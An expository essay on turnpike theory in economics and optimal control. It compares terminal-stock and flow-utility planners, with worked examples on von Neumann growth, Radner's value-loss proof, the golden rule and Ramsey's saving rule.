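# Golden-rule and modified-golden-rule turnpikes: how valuing consumption along the way changes accumulation

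## Two kinds of goal and the model used to compare them

Turnpike theory is a part of economics and of optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time towards a goal. Its central finding is that the best long-term plan usually stays close to one particular path for most of its duration, and that this path hardly depends on what the planner owns at the start or has to hand over at the end. Economists call that path the turnpike, after the American toll road. They discovered the pattern while asking how a country should build up its capital, but *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (Faulwasser and Grüne, 2020) also lists uses of it in aircraft design and in the control of chemical reactors.

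What the turnpike does depend on is the goal. Imagine two planners who each own a copy of the same economy, with the same capital on the first day and the same last day. One has a terminal-stock objective: all that counts is how much capital exists at the end. The other has a flow-utility objective: what counts is how well people live at every date along the way, added up over the whole period. (A planner can be anything that chooses such a path, whether a finance ministry, a family or an AI agent trained on a reward.)

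If each planner receives a tonne of grain, the terminal-stock planner sows all of it, because eating any would leave less to sow and bring no benefit under that goal. The flow-utility planner values eating today but also values sowing, because a bigger harvest allows bigger meals later. That planner sows until the enjoyment given up today by sowing a little more equals the future enjoyment it would bring. Both planners have the same technology, so their plans differ only because their goals treat consumption differently. Working out the size of that difference requires a model.

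### One good, one equation

A stock is a quantity at a moment, such as the tonnes of grain in a barn. A flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as the tonnes that people eat in a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) describes the simplest economy in which the two interact: there is a single good, and people can either consume it or add it to the stock that produces more of it. That productive stock is capital. Adding wear and tear to the encyclopedia's version gives

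dk/dt = f(k) − δk − c.

Here k is the capital stock and f(k) is the output it yields per year. Depreciation, δk, is the capital that wears out each year. Consumption, c, yields utility now but leaves less to invest. Saving is output minus consumption, f(k) − c. The capital stock grows when saving exceeds depreciation and shrinks when saving is less than depreciation. The planner chooses only c at each date.

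The running example uses f(k) = k^(1/3) and δ = 0.05, with no population growth or technical progress. Eight times as much capital therefore only doubles output. Returns diminish because some other input, such as land or labour, stays the same size however much anyone invests. Economists call this input a fixed factor. But depreciation rises in proportion to capital.

| Stock k | Output per year | Depreciation per year | Consumption that keeps the stock constant |
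|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 27 | 3.00 | 1.35 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 |
| 89.4 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the largest stock this economy can maintain, which requires saving all output. With zero consumption, the stock stays constant when output equals depreciation: k^(1/3) = 0.05k, so k^(2/3) = 20 and k = 20^(3/2), or about 89.4. Above that level, the stock shrinks even with no consumption. At k = 125, for example, output is 5 and depreciation is 6.25. The last column also rises and then falls, and the stock at its peak is the golden rule, the natural long-run target for a planner who values consumption equally at every date.

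Suppose the economy starts with a stock of 8 and the planners have a century. If nobody consumes, k^(2/3) follows a linear equation, and its gap below 20 shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 30 years. The stock therefore reaches 53.0 after 30 years, 75.3 after 60 and 85.6 after 100. The terminal-stock planner would choose this path, since any consumption lowers the final stock in a one-good economy. A planner who instead holds the stock at 8 can allow consumption of 1.6 a year for the whole century. A flow-utility planner would normally choose neither extreme, but the two paths show roughly how far the outcomes under the two goals could differ.

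A century of zero consumption can be read as a century in which people consume only what they need to live. Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, counted workers' necessities as an input to production and assumed that people consume nothing else and reinvest the rest. On this reading, f(k) is output after subsistence.

### What the flow-utility planner adds up

The terminal-stock planner maximises one number, k(T), where the horizon T is the length of the plan. The flow-utility planner must first reduce a whole path of consumption to one number, which requires two further choices.

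Utility, u(c), measures how good a level of consumption is. Most economists assume that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot, and a common formula makes the value of one extra unit equal to c^(−θ). The number θ is the curvature. At θ = 0 utility is linear, so an extra unit is always worth the same. At θ = 1 utility is logarithmic, and doubling consumption halves the value of an extra unit. At θ = 2 doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter. Curvature makes a planner prefer steady consumption. With logarithmic utility, consuming 2 in each of two years gives a total utility of 1.39, while consuming 1 and then 3 gives only 1.10, whereas with linear utility both plans give the same total.

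Discounting is the other choice. A planner with discount rate ρ multiplies utility at date t by e^(−ρt), so that later enjoyment counts for less. Small rates bite over long periods: at about 0.7% a year utility a century away has half the weight of utility now, and at 3% it takes only 23 years to lose half. Putting the pieces together, the flow-utility planner maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt, from t = 0 to t = T.

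Setting ρ to zero weighs all dates equally. With a positive ρ, the planner settles at the modified golden rule, which has a smaller capital stock than the golden rule.

Capital left over on the last day adds nothing to the integral, so a flow-utility planner with no other instructions would run the stock down before the plan ended. Economists usually prevent this by fixing a final stock that the planner must leave behind. Frank Ramsey, who founded this line of work, did so in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) for a person with a limited lifespan who wants to leave heirs a set amount larger than the initial capital. He found that if life is short, the person saves throughout. If life is long enough, the person saves until capital exceeds the bequest, then spends it back down to that level, which Ramsey called "splashing".

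### The road

That detour above the bequest is a small example of the turnpike pattern. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow named the pattern in their 1958 textbook *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis*, where they compared the best path of growth to "a turnpike paralleled by a network of minor roads". The minor roads are the quickest route between two towns that are close together and far from the highway, but if the towns are far enough apart, it is faster to drive to the highway, cover most of the distance on it and leave near the end, even though this adds some miles. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, Samuelson compared a twenty-year development plan to a drive from Boston to Los Angeles. He also mentioned a "triple limit", in which a plan with a long enough horizon stays within any chosen distance of the turnpike, however small, for as close to all of its time as one likes.

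Control theorists describe the turnpike property by the time a plan spends away from the turnpike. In Faulwasser and Grüne's version, the time that an optimal plan spends outside a chosen band around the turnpike has an upper limit that does not grow with the horizon. If the limit is 40 years, a 50-year plan might be near the turnpike for only a fifth of its length, while a 400-year plan must be near it for at least nine tenths. The result does not guarantee that a short plan ever gets close.

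Faulwasser and Grüne's fishery example shows the three stages. The manager chooses a fishing rate between 0 and 5, and the objective adds up the value of the catch, net of costs, over the period. Without fishing, the density of fish would settle at 5. The best density to hold is 2.75, with a fishing rate of 2.25. If the water starts out thinly stocked, the manager does not fish until the density climbs to 2.75. If it starts out crowded, the manager fishes at the full rate until the density drops to 2.75. The density then stays at that level until near the end, when the manager fishes at the full rate because leftover fish add nothing to the objective. Different starting densities and horizons change how long each stage lasts but not the density held in the middle stage.

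In smoother problems the plan approaches the turnpike without quite reaching it. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, show that with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the distance from the turnpike at date t is at most a constant times [e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t))], where ν is a positive rate and T is the length of the plan. With ν = 0.1 and a 200-year plan, the bracketed sum is 0.37 at year 10, 0.007 at year 50 and below 0.0001 at the midpoint, then rises symmetrically over the second half. A planner therefore loses little by following the simple plan of moving to the turnpike, staying there, and leaving in time to meet the final requirement. For non-linear problems their estimate holds only locally, and the analysis still doesn't cover some simple examples.

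The turnpike is a constant level in the fishery, but in the economics of the 1950s it was a pattern of growth. An economy with many goods has balanced growth when all its stocks rise at the same rate, so that 100 tractors and 300 tonnes of seed become 104 tractors and 312 tonnes a year later. Von Neumann described this as expansion "without change of structure". He assumed that labour and natural resources could expand without limit, so no fixed factor limited growth. The von Neumann path is the fastest balanced growth possible when all output is reinvested. The running example has only one good, so there are no proportions to maintain, and its turnpikes are constant stocks because its fixed factor stops growth.

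### Early, middle and late

"Turnpike" has come to mean more than one thing. The economist Lionel McKenzie's survey *Turnpike Theory* (1976) sorted the results into three types, and *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry* (Khan and Piazza, 2009) describes how the usage drifted afterwards.

A middle turnpike concerns finite plans that may have different starting and final stocks. For example, two flow-utility planners might have the same tastes and the same long horizon, but one starts with a stock of 8 and must leave 30, while the other starts with 60 and must leave 5. Their stocks will be close together in the middle decades. An early turnpike concerns plans that start with the same stock but must leave different final stocks. These plans stay close together in the opening years and diverge only as the end approaches. This is useful in practice because today's saving decision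 barely depends on a target set for the distant future. A late turnpike concerns plans with no final date, which start from different stocks and draw together over time.

The middle version is the original, and it is the one the road image describes. By 1986, though, McKenzie was presenting the late version as the main theory and the others as "other types", and Khan and Piazza note that some later authors use "turnpike" only for the late version. The middle version is the natural one for comparing the two kinds of goal, since a terminal-stock objective has no meaning without a final date.

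### From final stocks to consumption

The flow-utility objective is the older of the two. In 1928 Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save, and answered by adding up enjoyment over all future time without discounting. A planner who values consumption may still save a lot. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with £500 a year ought to save about £300. According to Gaspard (2009), in *Ramsey's theory of National Saving*, the paper was then forgotten for about thirty-five years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the neglect to the Depression, when economists wanted to know how to put idle workers and factories back to use, whereas Ramsey had assumed full employment. Von Neumann's growth model, presented at Princeton in 1932 and published in German in 1937, assumed that everything beyond necessities is reinvested. Samuelson connected that model to optimal planning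 in a memorandum dated 29 June 1949 for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He spent part of the 1950s on what he later called a "fruitless search" for a proof of the turnpike theorem, and his 1958 book with Dorfman and Solow brought the idea to a wider public.

In the decade after that book, theorists returned to Ramsey's question, shifting their attention from the utility of final stocks to the path of consumption. The question had some urgency because newly independent countries were drawing up long-run development plans. In 1965 David Cass, then a graduate student at Stanford, and Tjalling Koopmans, an established theorist, each published a model in which the planner maximises the utility of consumption over time. Many economists have treated the two papers as independent discoveries, but Spear and Young argue in *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth* that ideas passed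 between the two men through Cass's supervisor, Hirofumi Uzawa. Cass recalled that he learned of Ramsey's paper only after writing the first chapter of his thesis, and that he was "a bit embarrassed about it".

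## When only the final stock counts

A planner who values only the final stock has nothing to decide when there is a single good, because investing everything is always best. With several goods, the planner has to choose what the stock consists of at each date. A country that wants as many tractors as possible in thirty years should not build only tractors now, since tractor factories also need steel, machine tools and food for their workers. The method for choosing the mix of goods comes from von Neumann's growth model, although he developed it to study which production methods a competitive economy would use, and at what prices.

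### Von Neumann's growth model

Von Neumann described an economy as a list of activities. Each activity uses up fixed amounts of some goods at the start of a period and yields fixed amounts of goods at the end, and doubling its scale doubles both. A ploughing activity can take in seed and a new tractor and yield grain and a one-year-old tractor, since used tractors count as a different good from new ones. Building a house over three years becomes three activities in a row, with partly built houses as the goods in between. The list may include several ways of making the same thing, and part of the problem is to find which are worth using.

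When all stocks grow in fixed proportions, they all multiply by the same growth factor each period. A factor of 1.04 means growth of 4%. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012), which applies the same equations to biology, describes the task as finding the largest growth factor that the whole system can sustain. The good that grows most slowly sets the limit. If the largest factor is below 1, the economy cannot avoid shrinking.

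Take an economy with two goods and one way of making each. A unit of good 1 takes 0.2 units of good 1 and 0.4 of good 2. A unit of good 2 takes 0.3 of good 1 and 0.1 of good 2. Dividing each good's output by the amount used up gives the growth that each could sustain:

| Output of goods 1 and 2 | Inputs of goods 1 and 2 | Output ÷ input, good 1 | Output ÷ input, good 2 | Growth factor both can sustain |
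|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 2.86 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 6 and 5 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 2.22 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 1.25 |

The best mix is 1:1, at which the economy doubles every period. This is its von Neumann path. Because growth compounds, an economy that keeps to a 2:1 mix grows about eightfold after 20 periods, while one that keeps to 1:1 grows about a millionfold.

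Because the model counts workers' necessities as inputs, the 0.4 units of good 2 that go into good 1 might include the meals of the people who make it. If workers come to need an extra 0.1 of good 2 for each unit of either good they make, the highest growth factor falls from 2 to about 1.70, and the best mix shifts to 1.29 units of good 2 for each unit of good 1. After 20 periods, the economy is about a 25th of the size it would have been. A terminal-stock planner provides these necessities because production stops without them, but has no reason to provide more.

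### The prices that go with the fastest path

Von Neumann's model also gives a price for each good and an interest rate. In the example, good 1 has a price of 4 and good 2 a price of 3. The inputs for a unit of good 1 cost 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 2, and the output sells for 4. The inputs for a unit of good 2 cost 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and the output sells for 3. Both activities double the money put into them, so a producer who borrows at 100% interest per period breaks even.

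Two rules connect prices to production. If the economy makes more of a good than it can use, the price of that good is zero. If an activity makes a loss after interest, nobody runs it. Suppose someone invents a way to make one unit of good 1 from 0.6 units of good 1 alone. The input costs 2.4 and the output sells for 4, a return of only 1.67 times the outlay, which doesn't cover interest. Producers therefore don't use the method. Although it is simpler, it would slow the economy's growth.

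Von Neumann proved that the growth factor and the interest factor, both 2 here, are always equal, and that the technology alone fixes their value, even where several mixes or several sets of prices are possible. His proof assumed that every activity uses or produces at least a little of every good, so that the economy cannot split into unconnected parts. The shared value is both the highest growth factor that is technically possible and the lowest interest factor at which some set of prices leaves no activity with a profit. In this example, only the 4:3 prices bring the interest factor down to 2. At equal prices, making good 2 would multiply money by 2.5, so the interest factor would have to be at least 2.5 to remove the profit.

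At these prices, neither activity more than doubles the value of its inputs, so no plan, balanced or not, can more than double the value of the whole stock in one period. Radner's proof of the turnpike theorem relies on this limit.

### Two planners who want different things

None of this yet shows that a planner should follow the von Neumann path. A planner who wants only good 1 does not value a 1:1 mix for its own sake, but working backwards from the last day shows why such a planner would still hold one.

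To end with 100 units of good 1, the planner needs 20 units of good 1 and 40 of good 2 one period earlier, a ratio of 0.5. Making those takes 16 units of good 1 and 12 of good 2 the period before, a ratio of 1.33. The planner needs 6.8 and 7.6 units one period before that, and 3.64 and 3.48 another period back. The same arithmetic works for a second planner who wants only good 2.

| Periods before the end | Good 1 per unit of good 2, planner who wants only good 1 | Good 1 per unit of good 2, planner who wants only good 2 |
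|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

In a plan of 50 periods, the two planners hold almost the same mix of goods for the first 45, although each wants to end with a different good.

The algebra shows why the goals fade quickly. One unit of good 1 is the sum of a balanced part, 4/7 of a unit of each good, and an unbalanced part, 3/7 of a unit of good 1 minus 4/7 of a unit of good 2. Going back one period halves the balanced part and shrinks the unbalanced part to a fifth of its size. The unbalanced part also changes sign, because making each good takes more of the other good than of itself. Relative to the balanced part, the imbalance therefore falls to 40% of its previous size with each step back, and to about 0.01% of its original size after ten steps.

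A unit of good 1 on the last day requires 4/7 of a balanced unit of stock long before, scaled down for growth, and a unit of good 2 requires 3/7. The 4:3 prices therefore reflect the relative amounts of early stock needed to produce each good.

The start of the plan needs adjusting too. Suppose the planner begins with 100 units of good 1 and 300 of good 2, with many periods to go. A long plan needs nearly equal amounts, and this economy can't turn spare good 2 directly into good 1, so about 200 units of good 2 go unused at the start. An extra unit of good 2 then would add nothing to the final stock. At later dates both goods have value. If the planner knew in advance of an extra delivery at date 1, a unit of good 1 would add 0.67 times as much to the final stock as a unit of good 2. At dates 2, 3 and 4 the ratio is 1.78, 1.19 and 1.39, approaching the von Neumann price ratio of 4/3. Tsukui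 (1966), in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, proved that in a broad class of economies, including this one, each good's value to the planner stays near its von Neumann price for most of a long plan, just as the stocks stay near the von Neumann path.

### From conjecture to theorem

Samuelson was the first to suspect a general pattern here. *Turnpike Theory, a Current Perspective* (Khan and Piazza, 2018) describes his 1949 memorandum as a response to von Neumann's challenge about how economists had received the growth model. Samuelson wanted to show that a planner with a fixed starting stock and a fixed last day would choose to keep the economy near von Neumann's path most of the time.

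The 1958 book by Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow states the result for a planner who fixes the proportions of the final stock and maximizes its size. This is the triple limit of Samuelson's Nobel lecture, and the von Neumann mix is the turnpike. *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* (2014) credits chapter 12 of the book with what seems to be the first turnpike result.

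The proof was more limited than the claim. It covered only two goods, had a gap, and was local, applying only to plans already close to the von Neumann path. It was local because, as Khan and Piazza describe it, Samuelson's approach replaced the equations for the best plan with linear ones that are accurate only near that path. The solutions to the linear equations come in pairs, one shrinking over time and the other growing at the same rate. In a long plan the growing part must start out tiny, or it would carry the stocks far from the path before the end. So the plan approaches the path early, while the shrinking part dies out, and leaves it late, when the growing part becomes large. But a planner who starts with 1 tractor and 1,000 tonnes of seed is far from any balanced mix, and an approximation that holds only near the path cannot show that this planner would ever approach it.

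Roy Radner, a mathematical economist at Berkeley, removed the restriction in 1961. SAET's *In Memoriam* (2022), an obituary from a society of economic theorists, treats Samuelson's idea as a conjecture until then. Radner's theorem covers any number of goods and any starting mix that contains some of each. According to the abstract of Radner's *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States* (1973), a reprint of the 1961 paper, the best paths stay close to the von Neumann path except for a finite number of periods, and this number does not depend on the length of the plan. The 1958 result is weaker on this point, since under it the time away from the path can grow with the horizon as long as it shrinks as a fraction of the plan.

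### Radner's value-loss proof

The proof shows that a plan loses a fixed percentage of value in each period away from the turnpike, so a plan with too many such periods does worse than an ordinary alternative.

An economy with more flexible production shows this best. Suppose x₁ units of good 1 and x₂ units of good 2 can yield any outputs y₁ and y₂ that satisfy

y₁² + y₂² ≤ 8·x₁·x₂.

One unit of each good can then become two units of each, so the 1:1 mix again doubles every period. The two goods now have equal prices, say 1 each. A stock worth x₁ + x₂ can produce output worth at most 4√(x₁x₂). Dividing output value by stock value gives a maximum growth factor of 2.00 at a 1:1 mix, but only 1.89 at 2:1 and 1.73 at 3:1. Koopmans (1964) also tracks growth this way in *Economic Growth at a Maximal Rate*, using what he calls von Neumann value.

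Suppose the planner starts with 100 units of good 1 and 300 of good 2, and wants as much of good 1 as possible after T periods. The proof has four steps.

1. Find a simple plan to compare against. The planner could throw away 200 units of good 2 and let the remaining 100 of each double until the end. This crude plan finishes with 100 × 2^T units of good 1, so the best plan must finish with at least as much.

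2. Put a price on leaving the turnpike. Count a period as "off the turnpike" if the planner enters it with at least twice as much of one good as of the other. In such a period, value grows by a factor of at most 1.89, which is 94.3% of the maximum. In every other period it grows by a factor of at most 2.

3. Add up the losses. The starting stock is worth 400. If the plan is off the turnpike for τ periods, its final stock is worth at most 400 × 2^T × 0.943^τ. Since good 1 has a price of 1, the plan cannot finish with more units of good 1 than that.

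4. Compare the two. The best plan needs 100 × 2^T ≤ 400 × 2^T × 0.943^τ. The 2^T cancels, leaving 0.943^τ ≥ 1/4, and so τ can be at most 23.

The argument depends on the cancellation in the fourth step. A longer horizon benefits both plans equally, but losses from being off the turnpike persist because every later period multiplies a smaller stock. The limit is therefore 23 whether the plan lasts 50 periods or 5,000.

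With α for the growth factor, p for the von Neumann prices, y₀ and y_T for the first and last stocks, and b for a balanced stock that the planner could carve out of y₀, the general version is

α^T·U(b) ≤ U(y_T) ≤ m·p·y_T ≤ m·δ^τ·α^T·p·y₀.

Here U is the planner's score for the final stock, m is the highest score obtainable per unit of value, and δ is the share of maximum growth a plan can still achieve off the turnpike. Dividing by α^T gives a lower bound on δ^τ and therefore an upper bound on τ.

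The bound is often far higher than the actual number of periods off the turnpike. In this example, the best plan starts only the first period off the turnpike. It reaches a 1:1 mix with its first output, keeps that mix, and turns everything into good 1 in the last period. The bound also rises if the band around the turnpike is narrower. Counting a mix of 1.5:1 as off the turnpike raises it from 23 periods to 67, because smaller departures reduce growth less. The argument also doesn't show when the periods off the turnpike occur. In 1964, Hukukane Nikaidô showed, under somewhat stronger assumptions, that they fall at the beginning and the end.

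Radner singled out two conditions as the most restrictive. One concerns the planner's goal, and the other requires the von Neumann path to be the only direction of growth that breaks even at the von Neumann prices. The economy with fixed recipes does not meet the second condition, because both of its activities, and every combination of them, break even. A planner there can hold a lopsided mix for a period without losing any value.

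The turnpike result still holds, but for a different reason. The backward calculation shows that a plan can use up all of its stocks for many periods in a row only if it stays very close to 1:1 until near the end. A long plan that strays from this ratio must leave some stock idle, and that waste lowers its value. Tsukui proved a version of this result for economies of this kind. For most of the planning period, the best plans run only combinations of activities that break even at the von Neumann prices.

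Changing technology is a harder complication, since the fastest balanced path this year may not be the fastest in ten years. Keeler (1970), in *A Twisted Turnpike*, let production possibilities vary over time and found that long efficient plans still stay close to one another for most of their length. The path they share is difficult to work out, however. McKenzie later used the value-loss method in models that change over time and need not have any best balanced path.

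### What the theorem assumes about the goal

Radner's theorem requires the score for the final stock to be homogeneous. In the simplest case, doubling the final amount of every good doubles the score. The score could be the number of units of good 1, the value of the final stock at fixed prices, or the number of complete sets of one tractor and three tonnes of seed. In each case the planner prefers a larger stock with the same proportions, and planners can disagree only about the proportions. The theorem shows that this disagreement matters only near the end.

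A goal with a limit does not meet the condition. If a planner wants 500 units of good 1 and gains nothing from a 501st, many plans will reach the target over a long enough horizon. Some follow the von Neumann path, while others waste most of their resources along the way. The planner has no reason to choose growth at the maximum rate, so the incentive to approach the turnpike comes from always wanting more final stock as well as from caring only about the final stock.

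The goal also includes no penalty for waiting, because consumption before the final date does not count. The discount rate and the curvature of utility, which describe a flow-utility planner's tastes, therefore have no effect on the choice of plan. Discounting multiplies every plan's score by the same factor, e^(−ρT), so the ranking stays the same. When the outcome is certain, curvature does not change the ranking either, because the plan with the largest final stock also has the largest logarithm of that stock.

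This depends on the last day being fixed. Suppose instead that a planner with a discount rate of 3% can choose when to stop in the one-good running example, with a starting stock of 8 and no consumption. Waiting another year is worthwhile only while the stock grows by more than 3% a year. Growth falls to that rate after about 23 years, when the stock is 44.2, roughly half of the ceiling. In the two-good economy, where the stock doubles every period forever, the same planner would never want to stop unless a period were very long.

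### The same goal with a fixed factor

Unlike von Neumann's economy, the running example has a fixed factor. If that factor is land and we count land as a good, no activity can return more land than it used, so land has a growth factor of 1. Under balanced growth, an economy can grow no faster than its slowest-growing good, so the whole economy's highest sustainable growth factor is also 1. This limit would not apply if machines could replace every scarce input.

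When the highest sustained growth rate is zero, the growth rate no longer determines a single best path, because holding the stock at 8 or at 64 gives the same zero growth. The terminal-stock objective does determine one, because the planner wants the largest stock that the land can support. The best plan therefore saves everything and moves toward the ceiling of 89.4. Growth slows on the way, from 20% a year at a stock of 8 to 6.1% at 27 and 1.25% at 64.

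This path still has the main feature of a turnpike, since a long enough plan spends most of its time near the ceiling. Starting from 8, the stock takes about 95 years to come within 5% of the ceiling. A 100-year plan therefore spends almost all of its time outside that band, while a 1,000-year plan spends less than a tenth of its time outside it. The path does not turn away from the ceiling at the end, though, because the planner wants the stock to be at the ceiling on the last day.

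Near the ceiling, nearly all output goes to replacing worn-out capital, and the last few units of capital take decades to build. Each adds about 0.017 a year to output but requires 0.05 a year of output to maintain. A planner who valued consumption along the way even a little would therefore have a reason to stop short of the ceiling.

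## When consumption counts equally at every date: the golden rule

In the running example, sustainable consumption is 1.60 a year at a stock of 8 and 1.65 at a stock of 27. It peaks at a stock between these two, called the golden-rule stock.

### The most that people can consume for ever

Holding the stock constant leaves f(k) − δk to consume. One more unit of capital adds f′(k) to yearly output and δ to yearly depreciation. As long as f′(k) is above δ, the extra unit pays for its own upkeep and leaves something over. Once f′(k) is below δ, the unit costs more to maintain than it yields. Sustainable consumption therefore peaks where

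f′(k) = δ.

Here f′(k) is (1/3)k^(−2/3), which equals 0.05 when k is 17.2. Output is then 2.58 a year, depreciation 0.86 and consumption 1.72. Koopmans's Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), calls this the point of "capital saturation" because more capital beyond it lowers output net of depreciation.

The ceiling is 5.2 times larger, and this ratio does not depend on the rate of depreciation. When output is k^α, the ceiling solves k^(α−1) = δ and the golden rule solves αk^(α−1) = δ, so the ceiling exceeds the golden rule by a factor of

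(1/α)^(1/(1−α)).

This factor is 3^1.5, or 5.2, when α is 1/3, 4 when α is 1/2, and 3.3 when α is 0.7. As α approaches 1, returns diminish more slowly and the factor falls towards e, about 2.7. So in any economy of this form, a terminal-stock planner builds towards a stock at least 2.7 times the golden-rule stock.

If the population grows at rate n, people must also equip new workers with capital, so the condition becomes f′(k) = n + δ, where k is capital per worker. With growth of 1% a year, the golden-rule capital stock falls to 13.1 units per worker and consumption per worker falls to 1.57. In both cases, the return on capital after depreciation equals the economy's growth rate, which is zero with a constant population and 1% with a growing one. The interest rate and the growth rate are also equal on the von Neumann path.

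Edmund Phelps named the rule in *The golden rule of accumulation* (Phelps, 1961), after the maxim about treating others as one would like to be treated. Each generation saves the share of its income that it would have wanted earlier generations to save. The committee's background paper for Phelps's Nobel Prize (2006) also presents the rule as a consequence of treating all generations equally. Koopmans (1965) states in *On the concept of optimal economic growth* that no feasible path can stay above golden-rule utility indefinitely. He also credits Maurice Allais, Jacques Desrousseaux, Joan Robinson, Trevor Swan and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker with solving the same problem independently.

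But the rule only compares constant stocks, as though a society could choose its starting stock. An economy that starts with 8 units would have to give up consumption to reach 17.2, and the rule does not show whether the sacrifice is worthwhile or how quickly to make it. Answering those questions requires comparing whole paths of consumption.

### Comparing endless futures

If every date has the same weight and time never ends, total utility is usually infinite. With logarithmic utility, consuming 1.72 a year gives utility of 0.543 a year, and consuming 1.60 gives 0.470. The first is better in every year, but both totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't show which is better. Discounting future utility would make both totals finite, but Ramsey rejected it as "ethically indefensible".

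Ramsey instead added up shortfalls from bliss, his name for the highest rate of enjoyment that an economy can reach or approach. Enjoyment might stop rising because more capital would no longer raise income, or because people had all they could want. Only the first is possible in the running example, where bliss is 0.543, the utility of consuming 1.72 a year. If a planner keeps the stock at 8, utility falls short of bliss by 0.073 every year, which adds up to an infinite loss over an endless future. Building the stock up to 17.2 makes the total shortfall finite, and the best plan that does this is the one with the smallest total.

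Ramsey's solution is a rule for saving. At every date,

net saving × value of an extra unit of consumption = bliss − current utility.

Net saving is what people add to the stock after covering depreciation. At a stock of 8, output after depreciation is 1.60. Under the rule, people consume 1.12 of this and add the other 0.48 to the stock.

John Maynard Keynes gave Ramsey a simple argument for the rule. Suppose people consume an extra 0.01 this year. Since they were adding 0.48 a year to the stock, this puts them about a fiftieth of a year behind schedule from then on. In effect, they spend a fiftieth of a year at today's utility instead of at bliss. Today's utility is 0.43 below bliss, so the delay lowers total utility by 0.009. The extra consumption raises it by the same amount, because an extra unit adds 1/1.12 to utility. If the two amounts differed, people could do better by saving a little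 more or a little less.

Oddly, the return on capital does not appear in the rule. Two countries with the same income, tastes and level of bliss should save the same amount, even if new capital earns 20% in one and 2% in the other. The first country reaches bliss sooner. Ramsey thought his most serious omission was the chance that wars or earthquakes would destroy what people had saved.

Koopmans explains that Ramsey needed such a device because no utility function can rank every possible consumption path, treat all dates equally and satisfy some other reasonable requirements, as he and his co-authors had shown. Ramsey avoided the problem by ranking only the paths that approach bliss fast enough, since every other path is clearly worse. Koopmans extended the method to growing populations by measuring shortfalls from the golden rule. He counted utility per worker, so a large generation has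 no more weight than a small one. He proved that, with this choice, exactly one path is best from any feasible starting stock. Along that path, the stock and consumption move steadily towards the golden rule, rising if the economy starts below it and falling if it starts above.

In 1965 Hiroshi Atsumi and von Weizsäcker independently found a way to compare paths without defining bliss at all. Their overtaking criterion compares running totals. One path is better than another if, from some date onwards, its total utility so far is always higher. (Von Weizsäcker's version also allows the totals to be equal.)

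One planner keeps the stock at 8 and consumes 1.60 a year forever. Another starts from the same stock and follows Ramsey's rule. The second planner consumes less than the first for about 27 years, and the second planner's running total catches up only in about year 89, after which it stays ahead. The overtaking criterion therefore ranks the second plan higher, and would do so however many years catching up took.

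The criterion also leaves some pairs of plans unranked. If the lead switches back and forth forever between two plans' running totals, neither plan overtakes the other. The one-good economy still has a best plan, because Ramsey's path eventually overtakes every other path.

### A chain hung between two stocks

A planner with a finite horizon has a finite total to maximise and needs no such criterion. Samuelson (1965), in *A catenary turnpike theorem involving consumption and the golden rule*, gave Ramsey's problem a finite horizon. The planner starts with a given capital stock, must leave a specified stock at the end, and maximises total undiscounted utility in between. If the horizon is long enough, the best plan spends most of its time near the golden rule.

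A small calculation shows why. If people postpone a unit of consumption, it earns the return on capital after depreciation, f′(k) − δ. In the best plan, the value of an extra unit of consumption must therefore fall at that same rate, or people would gain by moving consumption to a different date. With curvature θ, this means

dc/dt = (c/θ) × (f′(k) − δ).

Consumption grows while the stock is below the golden rule and shrinks while it is above.

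Now let x be the distance of the stock from 17.2, and y the distance of consumption from 1.72. Near the golden rule, a little more or less capital barely changes output after depreciation. The stock therefore grows by whatever people refrain from consuming, and dx/dt = −y. The return on capital falls by about 0.0019 for each extra unit of stock, so with logarithmic utility dy/dt = −1.72 × 0.0019 × x. Putting the two together gives

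d²x/dt² = λ²x, with λ² = 0.0033 and λ = 0.058.

The solutions have the form

x(t) = A·e^(−λt) + B·e^(λt).

The two roots are −0.058 and +0.058. The first term is the remaining influence of the starting stock, which halves every 12 years. The second is the influence of the stock that the planner must leave, which halves with every 12 years counted back from the last day. Greater curvature slows both declines because it makes the planner less willing to vary consumption. The half-life is 17 years at θ = 2 and 8.5 years at θ = 0.5.

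The roots match because the equation stays the same when time runs backwards. Without discounting, all dates count equally in the objective. Trélat and Zuazua describe an older result in which a long plan is very nearly two endless plans joined together, one running forwards from the starting stock to the turnpike and the other backwards from the final stock.

Suppose the planner starts with 22 units and must leave 22, so that both ends are 4.8 above the golden rule. The solution is then

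x(t) = 4.8 × cosh(λ(t − T/2)) / cosh(λT/2),

where cosh z is the average of e^z and e^(−z). The graph of cosh is a catenary, the curve of a chain hanging from two nails, although here it is stretched vertically. A longer horizon moves the nails further apart, and the middle of the chain sags closer to the golden rule without ever touching it.

| Length of plan | Distance from golden rule at midpoint, as a share of the distance at the ends | Share of the plan with the distance below a tenth of that at the ends |
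|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 85% | 0 |
| 50 years | 45% | 0 |
| 100 years | 11% | 0 |
| 200 years | 0.6% | 60% |
| 400 years | 0.002% | 80% |

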